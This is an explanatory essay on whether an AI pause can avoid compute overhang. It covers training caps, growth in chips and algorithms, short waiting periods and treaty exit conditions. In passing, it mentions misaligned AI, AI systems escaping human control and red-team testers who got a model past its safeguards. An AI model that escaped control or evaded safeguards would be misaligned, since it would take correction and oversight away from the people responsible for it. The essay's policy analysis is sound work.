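# Can an AI pause avoid overhang without global control of computing?

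## What is overhang, and what exactly do the critics claim?

An AI pause is a halt, by law or by agreement, to building more capable AI systems. Supporters want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. In 2023 thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the debate that followed in *Pause For Thought* (2023) and reported that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month version. One reason was that computer chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies would then rush to use all of the improvement at once.

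Overhang is the gap between the AI that available chips, algorithms and data would allow and the AI that companies have built. Companies could close this gap quickly once a restriction ends. Some critics of a pause argue that governments could prevent overhang only by freezing hardware, research and data together, which would amount to governing the world's computing.

### What goes into a model, and what a cap stops

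Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, depend on computing power, data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert review on the legal blog Inside Privacy, attributes recent progress to all three. During training, chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on the data. This computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

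European Union guidelines calculate the count by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, the operations each can perform per second, and the share of that peak the job achieves. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, applies the rule to one stage of training, in which 128 chips ran for just under twelve days at an estimated 85 percent of their peak. The result is 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/400 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

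Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Each copy needs far less hardware than training did. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' 2023 essay *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. But training and inference use the same kind of chip, as the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A company that buys chips to serve its customers during a pause can use them for training as soon as the pause ends.

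Most pause proposals centre on a training cap, a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. The EU's AI Act already uses a FLOP threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but no ban. A training cap would ban runs above the limit but would still allow chip production, inference, smaller models, data collection and research on better methods.

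### Overhang as a product

The quantity that matters for capability is effective compute, physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = chips × time × algorithmic efficiency

The FLOP count depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the efficiency gain as f if an old method needed C operations to reach a result and a new one needs C/f. Better data counts as an efficiency gain here too, since it also cuts the computation needed for a given result. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in that requirement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year, so a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta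 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median closer to tenfold, but from little data and by a method it rates as quite unreliable.

Suppose nobody trains a new model during a pause, while the stock of AI chips grows K-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows A-fold. The first company to train a model afterwards can use K × A times as much effective compute as was used for the last model before the pause. K is the hardware overhang and A is the algorithmic overhang. In Gan's scenario, computing doubles every six months, so K is 4 after a year. If A is 3, the product is 12. Freezing chips alone would reduce it to 3, and freezing algorithms alone would reduce it to 4.

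A cap on training compute creates less algorithmic overhang than a total halt. Under a cap, companies keep training models up to the limit with the latest methods, so most algorithmic progress improves AI right away, and only chips accumulate. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a cap therefore does not pause AI at all, because data and algorithms keep improving beneath it. Some algorithmic overhang would remain, since certain improvements help more in larger training runs and their full benefit would have to wait until the cap rose.

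Anton Leicht, a critic of pauses, sees "little to no 'compute overhang'" in AI so far. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), he argues that technical breakthroughs have arrived roughly as soon as existing computing made them feasible. If so, a pause would itself create nearly all the overhang that exists when it ends. There is probably a little overhang already, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A developer with GPT-5's methods and Grok 4's training compute could presumably have built a better model than either.

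Other writers use the word in other senses. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful AIs exists before anyone has written the software, so the first such system would soon have many copies. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Either condition could exist without a pause, so evidence that it exists is little help in judging what a pause would add.

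### Level and speed

The worry about overhang is about how quickly AI will advance once a pause is over. People tend to confuse it with the worry about how capable AI will be at that point.

AI Impacts compares two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind and there is no overhang. In the second, progress has an underlying curve, and companies jump back up to it as soon as they are allowed to. The pause then causes no lasting delay, and two years' worth of change happens all at once. In both models, AI is never more capable than it would have been without the pause.

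The truth is probably somewhere in between. A company will do a 10²⁸ FLOP training run better if it did a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before, and AI progress brings in revenue, talent and tools that lead to more progress. A pause gives up some of these benefits. Other technologies offer little evidence either way, though *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds a partial example of overhang in the land speed record. The record made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963. It then rose extremely fast for two years because of better engines, but didn't quite reach the old trend line.

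Gan's equations show how a pause can delay AI and speed it up at once. They follow a laboratory from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything, a stretch that takes 18 months at full speed in the scenario. Now let the laboratory pause for 12 months at the start while its computing keeps growing. If t₀ is the month in which a milestone arrives at full speed and t the month in which it arrives after the pause, then

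2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 1

because research capacity doubles every year and the pause forgoes one unit of it. Putting in 18 for t₀ gives a t of about 23. The final system arrives some five months late, so the level is lower for a while. But the laboratory has covered the whole distance in about 11 months of work instead of 18. And this is hardware overhang only, as nothing in the model improves the algorithms during the wait.

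Alexander argues that speed matters even if the end point is the same, because gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they face powerful ones. AI Impacts adds that time is most valuable just before AI reaches very dangerous capabilities, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. A jump in capabilities would shorten that period.

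Overhang does harm only if somebody gets to use the stored potential, so it does none under a stable restriction that nobody can evade. It does harm when a government suddenly repeals the restriction or lets it lapse, or when a state runs a covert project, meaning a secret AI programme in breach of an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the covert case and argues that the more computing has grown during a pause, the sooner a cheating state reaches the frozen frontier and the less time the other side has to respond.

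### The critics' chain of premises

Matthew Barnett set out the fullest version of the critics' case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), written for the debate that Alexander reviewed. His argument has four premises, each of which depends on the one before.

1. **Overhang grows through every input left free.** Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. Nora Belrose pressed the hardware half of the point in the same debate. What it amounts to depends on how much overhang builds up if only the largest training runs stop.

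2. **Each input must therefore be frozen.** *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports this step with the claim that reducing one kind of overhang, whether in investment, hardware or software, only increases the others. The multiplication above points the other way, since holding one factor still shrinks the product. The premise fails if a short pause or a slow exit can keep overhang harmless with nothing frozen. It also fails if a freeze on AI computing is enough by itself, or if computing can safely keep growing while algorithms slow down, as in the "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026. It gains strength if a lasting pause has to restrict research and data as well.

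3. **Freezing them takes worldwide enforcement.** Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which survive because any country that breaks ranks profits, and expects the profit from AI to be far larger. Leicht likewise thinks that one sovereign state outside a treaty would be enough to derail it. Against this stands the narrowness of the chip supply chain. It has chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers or sites that whoever controls them controls what comes after. So the premise turns on whether control of that chain and of large data centres can hold.

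4. **Such enforcement is global government of computing.** Training gets cheaper every year. Barnett reckons that 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023, should eventually suffice for human-level AI, and that such a system might run on consumer devices. Algorithmic progress comes largely from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people now regard as free speech. How global and how intrusive the controls would have to be is the matter to settle here.

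Barnett concludes that a "global police state" is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause of more than a few decades, but is uncertain even of that. People often repeat this as a broader slogan, though a pause of two or five years would end long before anyone could train a frontier model on a laptop. Alexander accepts that a long pause would lead to limits on laptops but calls the fear of world dictatorship silly. Alexander argues that even voters who dislike AI won't let a treaty restrict their gaming computers, so it is more likely that nobody signs the treaty or that it doesn't work. The overhang problem would remain in either case.

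Here, "global control of computing" means binding limits on chips, AI research and data that cover every state able to build frontier AI. Whether such limits must also cover ordinary computers is an open question, and including that requirement in the definition would assume the critics' fourth premise.

### A ladder of control

Pause designs differ in which controls they use. It helps to arrange the controls by how far they reach into ordinary life.

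| Rung | Control | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A training cap alone | Chip production, inference, research, data |
| 2 | A limit on new chips | Existing chips, research, data |
| 3 | Tracking of all large chip clusters | Small clusters, research, data |
| 4 | Limits on research and data | Personal computers |
| 5 | Limits on consumer devices | Very little |

A design need not adopt every level of control in order. Under Plan A, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres while the total number of chips kept growing. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours a long halt, goes as far as limiting research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares two less extensive controls, caps on the operations a developer may use and caps on the hardware it may hold, and concludes that neither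 alone is likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The longer a pause lasts, the further up the ladder it has to move. If the same model needs a third as many chips each year, inspectors who watch only clusters of 10,000 chips will miss a comparable project two years later, when about 1,000 are enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large amount of computing from the start or expand what they monitor over time. If the trend continued long enough, they would have to monitor laptops. How soon that happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which the fourth rung is meant to lower.

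### No overhang, or little enough

Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what a pause has to achieve. If it must leave no overhang, then it fails if any input improves during the pause but goes unused, and the second premise follows almost by definition. If the overhang only has to be small enough for the pause to be worthwhile, we have to weigh the danger from faster progress afterwards against the benefits of the pause, and compare both with the risk of not pausing.

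The same pause can fail one standard and pass the other. Gan's 12-month wait at the start fails the first because it squeezes 18 months of development into 11. But it lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even assuming that safety research during the year achieves nothing, because the laboratory then spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The reduction in risk also assumes that the danger of each advance depends on its size, not its speed. If speed is dangerous in itself, as the critics believe, a pause could fail the second standard too, depending on the size of the overhang.

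## How much overhang builds up if only the largest training runs stop?

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose estimated the hardware overhang that a pause would leave behind. The estimate was based on Belrose's expectation that any pause governments would really adopt would still allow chip research. Neither the 2023 open letter nor the campaign group PauseAI called for a ban on that research. Such a ban would also be hard to achieve, because graphics chips are used in consumer electronics and in much commercial and scientific work.

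The next step is the rate of improvement. From 2006 to 2021, the computation that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If chips keep to that pace while training stands still, the same money buys this much more computation:

after 10 years: 2^(10/2.5) = 2⁴ = 16 times

after 20 years: 2^(20/2.5) = 2⁸ = 256 times

Companies could put all of it into training on the day the pause ended. Belrose fears a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AIs become far more capable within a short time, leaving researchers little time to find and fix faults. Belrose attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI (systems with aims their makers did not intend) to such jumps, and thinks lifting the pause gradually would soften the jump but not remove it.

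Cheaper chips also make existing models more capable, since a model does better when it can draft many answers, compare them and check its work. That alone would keep AI improving during the pause. These gains come as chips get cheaper, so they don't add to the overhang.

These figures make a short pause look nearly harmless because they leave out growth in spending and progress in algorithms. Two years of hardware progress comes to a factor of only 1.7, but the 2.5-year doubling reflects only changes in price. The world's stock of AI chips also grows because buyers spend more. Belrose's estimate doesn't include better algorithms either.

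### How fast chips are growing now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, which would raise Belrose's 16 to about 54. The estimate rests on only three years of sales, during which price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

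Total computing has grown faster still. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year and sales grow 2.5-fold, spending must be rising by about 68 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a similar figure, roughly 70 percent a year, for growth in the big cloud companies' capital spending. So somewhat more than half of the growth in computing comes from higher spending, and the rest from better chips.

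Spending can't rise like this for long. It is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and ten more years of 70 percent annual growth would make it about 200 times as large. The rate of 2.5 is therefore reasonable for a pause of a few years but poor for the decades Belrose had in mind.

### Three times a year, or sixty?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, work from a standard formula for a language model's prediction error:

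error = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that remains however large N and D are. To represent better methods, the researchers let each unit of N and D count for more each year. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

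More recent evidence partly supports this. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold fall a year to algorithms. That figure is for running models, not training them. For training, including its later stages, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

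*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, gives the highest of these figures. It scores models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it takes the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model, and fits a line to show how fast the required computation fell. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is almost 60-fold. Some lines are fitted to two or three models, and the slopes range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

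One pair of models makes the fast pace plausible. A small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series beat a much larger Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training computation. At that pace, the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to inference. The critic still thought 3-fold a year was too low for what MIRI was measuring.

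MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly the computation needed to reach a capability falls once some developer has reached it. Unlike the first developer, followers know that the capability can be reached, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's newsletter, used 3 percent of the training computation of the model it copied and kept 97 percent of its abilities, a reduction in computation of about thirtyfold. But distillation alone does not make a model more capable than the one it copies.

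60 is therefore the wrong rate for the jump after a pause. The jump depends on how much further better methods can take the leading developers, who have no stronger model to learn from during the pause. Sixty, or MIRI's central 20, measures how quickly everyone else catches up with them. If the chips needed fall 20-fold a year, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take 500 a year later, compared with more than 3,000 if they fall threefold. The fast rate should slow as followers run out of things to copy, but by then the leaders may have lost their advantage. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, expects newcomers to use a pause to draw level and then race the old leaders when it ends.

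### A two-year pause

Suppose a pause lasts two years, chips grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. The table compares the first training run after the pause with the largest one before it. The last column shows how long each jump would take at the normal rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier normally grows about 15-fold a year.

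| What stops | Growth in chips | Growth in algorithms and data | Jump in effective compute | Ordinary progress in the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs only | 6.25× | 9× | about 56× | 18 months |
| Large runs and chip growth | 1× | 9× | 9× | 10 months |
| Large runs and chip growth, with research at half speed | 1× | 3× | 3× | 5 months |
| Large runs, chip growth and all research and data work | 1× | 1× | 1× | none |

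Research might slow to half speed because experiments also need chips. Two years at half speed would yield one year's worth of improvement, or a factor of 3.

A cap alone leaves about 18 months of progress available at once. Freezing chips as well would remove a little under half of that. The rest comes from algorithms, which Belrose did not count, and it grows if algorithms improve faster. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, the jump after a cap would be 625-fold, or 100-fold with chips frozen. Faster algorithms would also have sped up ordinary progress, so the overhang after a cap rises only from 18 months to 20. The benefit of freezing chips changes more, because a freeze would still leave 14 months.

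Where lawmakers set the cap determines how much of the 56-fold gain arrives all at once. If they set it at the size of the largest run so far, users get the ninefold gain from algorithms during the pause. The extra chips alone then cause a roughly sixfold jump when the pause ends, equal to eight months of ordinary progress.

A stricter cap, at a ninth of that size, holds capabilities down more firmly and so builds up more overhang. If algorithms improve threefold a year, companies need the whole two years to get back to the old frontier. Nobody builds anything better in the meantime, and the full 56-fold overhang remains when the cap is lifted. If catch-up runs at 60-fold a year, companies are back at the frontier in about six months and use later improvements as they come.

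The table rests on several simplifying assumptions, the most important being that the stock of chips grows as fast as sales. This is true when sales have grown at a steady rate for some time, and it fits recent data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Growth may already be slowing, although Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of this. Chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running.

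The column for algorithms also includes data. Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that better data probably accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, because developers now filter their text, generate new material with other models and pay for examples for particular tasks. If a government froze research on training methods but did not restrict work on data, most of the 9 might remain.

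The table also assumes that the first run after the pause uses the same share of the world's chips as the last one before it, which probably makes the jump look too small. Frontier runs have grown fivefold a year while chip sales have grown 2.5-fold, because companies have used bigger clusters for longer. If a company made up that difference as well, the hardware factor would be 25 and the whole jump would be 225-fold, bringing AI to where it would have been without a pause.

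The table also assumes that an improvement in algorithms is equally useful at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those experiments were tiny by current standards, but new methods whose advantage also grows with scale would add to the jump.

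### Would a cap cut the investment?

All this assumes that companies go on buying chips and paying researchers as if there were no pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, disputes that, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that advances frontier AI: chips, chip factories, research, the software for running large training jobs, and people entering the field. Each of these is a bottleneck, so if all of them grow more slowly, less overhang builds up by the time the pause ends.

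The post also questions how quickly a company could use what has built up. Many steps must happen in sequence, so parts of an overhang may take nearly as long to work through after a pause as they would have without one. Suppose the dangerous last stretch of AI development would have lasted two years anyway. Researchers then lose time with advanced models only if companies use up the overhang in months. They would lose about a year if eighteen months of stored progress went into a single six-month run, but hardly any time if using it took several generations of models.

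Some evidence supports the claim about investment. Chip spending has come to depend on confidence in the future. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by five large cloud and internet companies was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. On September 14, 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were separating the companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. However, if investors had expected chip orders to collapse, Nvidia's shares would probably have fallen much further.

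Commenters under the post replied that the most likely pause is a cap on the largest training runs, which would leave most of the demand in place. People would want more and more inference from existing models, and developers would keep looking for ways to run those models cheaply. One commenter thought this would leave "90% of the problem with overhang".

Another estimate put the jump after three years at about 32,000-fold, by multiplying gains of 64-fold from hardware, 64-fold from algorithms and 8-fold from bigger budgets. The hardware figure assumes that chips improve fourfold every year for the same money. At the measured rate of 49 percent a year, the hardware gain over three years is 3.3-fold instead of 64-fold. The rates in the table, which already include rising budgets, give a total jump of about 420-fold over three years.

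Figures published in 2026 support the commenters on the main point. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of the research computing budget at OpenAI and, at two smaller Chinese companies, 22.6 percent (MiniMax) and 12.3 percent (Z.ai). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and inference, so final runs would have used roughly 5 percent of its total. The five AI developers with the most computing together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. If the other four resemble OpenAI, a cap would directly remove only 2 or 3 percent of world demand.

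The indirect loss would be larger, since many experiments are run only to prepare for the next big training run. AI chips are so scarce that other buyers would use some of those freed up. By May 2026, the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of that year, and customers were paying for models it had already trained.

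Even a large fall in investment would leave a lot of overhang. Because sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, a year's purchases at the current pace equal about nine tenths of the existing stock. If spending on chips stopped growing on the first day of the pause but each dollar kept buying 49 percent more every year, the stock would still grow 3.8-fold in two years, and the jump after a cap would be about 34-fold. If spending instead halved overnight, the stock would grow 2.4-fold and the jump would be about 22-fold. If research also slowed to half speed, the jump would fall to about 7-fold. The reply to Belrose therefore works only if a pause slows research sharply, but a cap on the largest runs leaves researchers free to work.

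Which side is right depends on why buyers want chips. If they want capacity to run existing models, a cap would hardly change their plans, and most of the 56 would build up. But if they are buying because they expect much better models soon, a cap would remove their reason to spend. Over two years, the first explanation looks closer to the truth. Customers are short of computing now, and the largest data centres take about two years to build, as Epoch AI notes, so much of the new capacity would come from projects already under way. Over ten years, growth would have to come from investors who had seen no better model since the pause began, so the objection applies most strongly to Belrose's figures for ten and twenty years.

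## Can a short pause or a slow exit keep the overhang harmless?

The 56-fold jump in the two-year example depends partly on two assumptions: nobody trains a larger model during the pause, and the restriction then ends in a day. A government could instead keep each pause short, or lift a long one gradually, without freezing chips, research or data. If either approach keeps the overhang small enough, the critics are wrong to say that every input has to stop.

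### A wait of 90 days

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the number of signatories on July 28, which later rose to 1,171. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories worry that once AI systems automate AI research, progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They want the means to slow down if that proves necessary, since competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone, but they don't call for a pause.

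Amodei has since proposed one such means, a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law with five elements, including the speed limit. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first.

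How much overhang would 90 days create? Take a harsher rule than Amodei's, under which nobody trains any model at all for that time. At the growth rates used for the two-year pause, the sum is

chips: 2.5^(90/365) ≈ 1.25

algorithms: 3^(90/365) ≈ 1.3

together: about 1.6

The first model after the wait could use about 1.6 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Frontier AI normally gains that much in a little over two months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the jump is about 2.2 times, but ordinary progress is also faster, so the jump still equals less than two and a half months of progress at that faster rate.

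Repeated short halts stay mild as long as developers have time between them to use what has accumulated. Eight 90-day halts, about two years in total, together hold back as much effective compute as one two-year pause, but no single jump exceeds 1.6.

Amodei's own version would leave even less overhang. It restricts what a company does with a finished model, while training, chip purchases and research with older models all continue, so hardly anything lies idle. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, recommended the same kind of restriction earlier in November. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. annawang decided against also blocking the training of the next version, because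 methods would keep improving while training was stopped, creating algorithmic overhang, and because developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

A 90-day pause is short only at today's pace of research. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, algorithms would improve about 15-fold in 90 days instead of 1.3-fold, and a halt in training would leave a large overhang. Restricting the use of the newest model would then make more sense than halting training, since that model would be causing much of the speedup.

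### What a short wait buys

A rule that leaves so much running can't delay AI for long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a company's models. The median estimates were a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, but the distributions were very wide.

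Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by only 126 days. They explain that companies would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their figure fits Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both used the AI Futures Project's model. In September, Amodei had written about the benefits if pacing gained "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time.

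Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it stayed in place throughout. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had already argued that AI companies need to stop, not slow down, calls the 14 days plainly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

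Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its other research. In Lifland's model, this causes a net delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If that is roughly right, a company that postpones a training run later makes up nearly all of the lost time. This is overhang on a small scale, with a harmless jump after a pause that achieved almost nothing.

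A 90-day wait can provide time to examine a model before it helps design its successor. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to find, for example in large groups of AI agents or in very long tasks, so the wait may have to grow with capability. Ninety days is also too short for research that takes years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that no country could sustain so long a delay alone.

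A single country can impose a short wait, which is a great advantage over a long pause. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A delay of three and a half to five months fits within that lead, though with little to spare if the lead has narrowed. The rule also wouldn't require monitoring ordinary computing, since auditors would only need to see what a few companies do with their newest models.

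### Raising the cap in steps

A pause long enough for years of research would build up a large overhang, so how it ends matters a lot. Finke's paper on ending such a pause, presented at a workshop in July 2026, assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a training cap and that some weaker states have not signed. The signatories would then raise the cap in steps, each taken when a certain condition is met, until it no longer restricts anyone.

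Finke rates seven candidates for the condition by four criteria. The most important is whether a candidate captures the real level of risk. The next two are whether it leaves states enough sovereignty and whether everyone can verify it, and the least important is whether earlier treaties provide a precedent.

| Condition for raising the cap | Captures the risk | Verifiable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
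| None in the treaty | Medium | High | The cap may outlast the danger |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Developers can prepare for it |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | States may dispute whether it is justified |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Opponents of an increase could stage incidents |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | It needs unusually close cooperation |
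| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts don't agree on what is enough |
| A condition that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | They may fail to agree |

Only progress in preparedness gets the top rating for capturing the risk, and Finke describes several ways to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the cap. Or the treaty could require a specific result, such as a highly capable model that paid testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. One company ran such a test for 3,000 hours, and no tester defeated the safeguards on all ten tasks. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments could therefore raise the cap too early if a limited test makes the condition look satisfied.

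Past treaties give little guidance on when to end an AI pause. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None contains criteria for deciding that its purpose has been fulfilled and it can end. They deal mainly with how a state may leave before then. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to devise their own criteria for ending it, which are the part of the treaty that matters most for overhang.

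A fixed end date is the simplest choice, and treaties often have one. But if developers are confident that governments won't renew the restriction, they can spend the remaining time preparing for a surge. They might order chips to arrive in the final month, or plan a training run in detail for the first day after the restriction ends. Finke notes that the treaty might then have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. A known date also reassures investors, which weakens the argument that a pause would reduce overhang by cutting investment.

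Finke's recommendation combines several of these conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

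This still allows the sudden exit that the design is meant to avoid. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, which is unlikely for so long, it would be almost 100 times as large after five years. If negotiations then failed, all of it would be released at once. It would be safer if the cap kept rising slowly by default whenever the parties failed to agree.

Under Finke's plan, a state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the signatories would have about that long to stay ahead. If no outside state could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out. The notice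 period gives other countries time to react, but it doesn't shrink the overhang, because the chips are already in place.

### How slow is slow enough?

Belrose argued that even in a phased exit, AI would advance faster during the stages than it would have without any pause. This must be true if AI is to catch up to the level it would otherwise have reached. But governments don't have to aim for that level, and whoever can impose a pause can presumably also choose a slow restart.

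Some arithmetic shows what that choice involves. Take a cap that lasts two years and is set at the size of the largest training run so far. Companies have used better algorithms as they arrived, so the main thing left over is the 6.25-fold growth in chips. Now let the cap rise g-fold a year while chips keep growing 2.5-fold. If training runs use the same share of the world's chips as before, the cap stops mattering after t years, where

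(g / 2.5)^t = 6.25

The table gives the result for several rates, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year throughout. Normal speed means the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute before the pause.

| How fast the cap rises | Time until it no longer matters | Speed of progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | Eight months of normal progress in one jump |
| Tenfold a year | 16 months | About a quarter faster than normal |
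| Fivefold a year | 2 years 8 months | Normal |
| Fourfold a year | 3 years 11 months | About 8 percent slower than normal |

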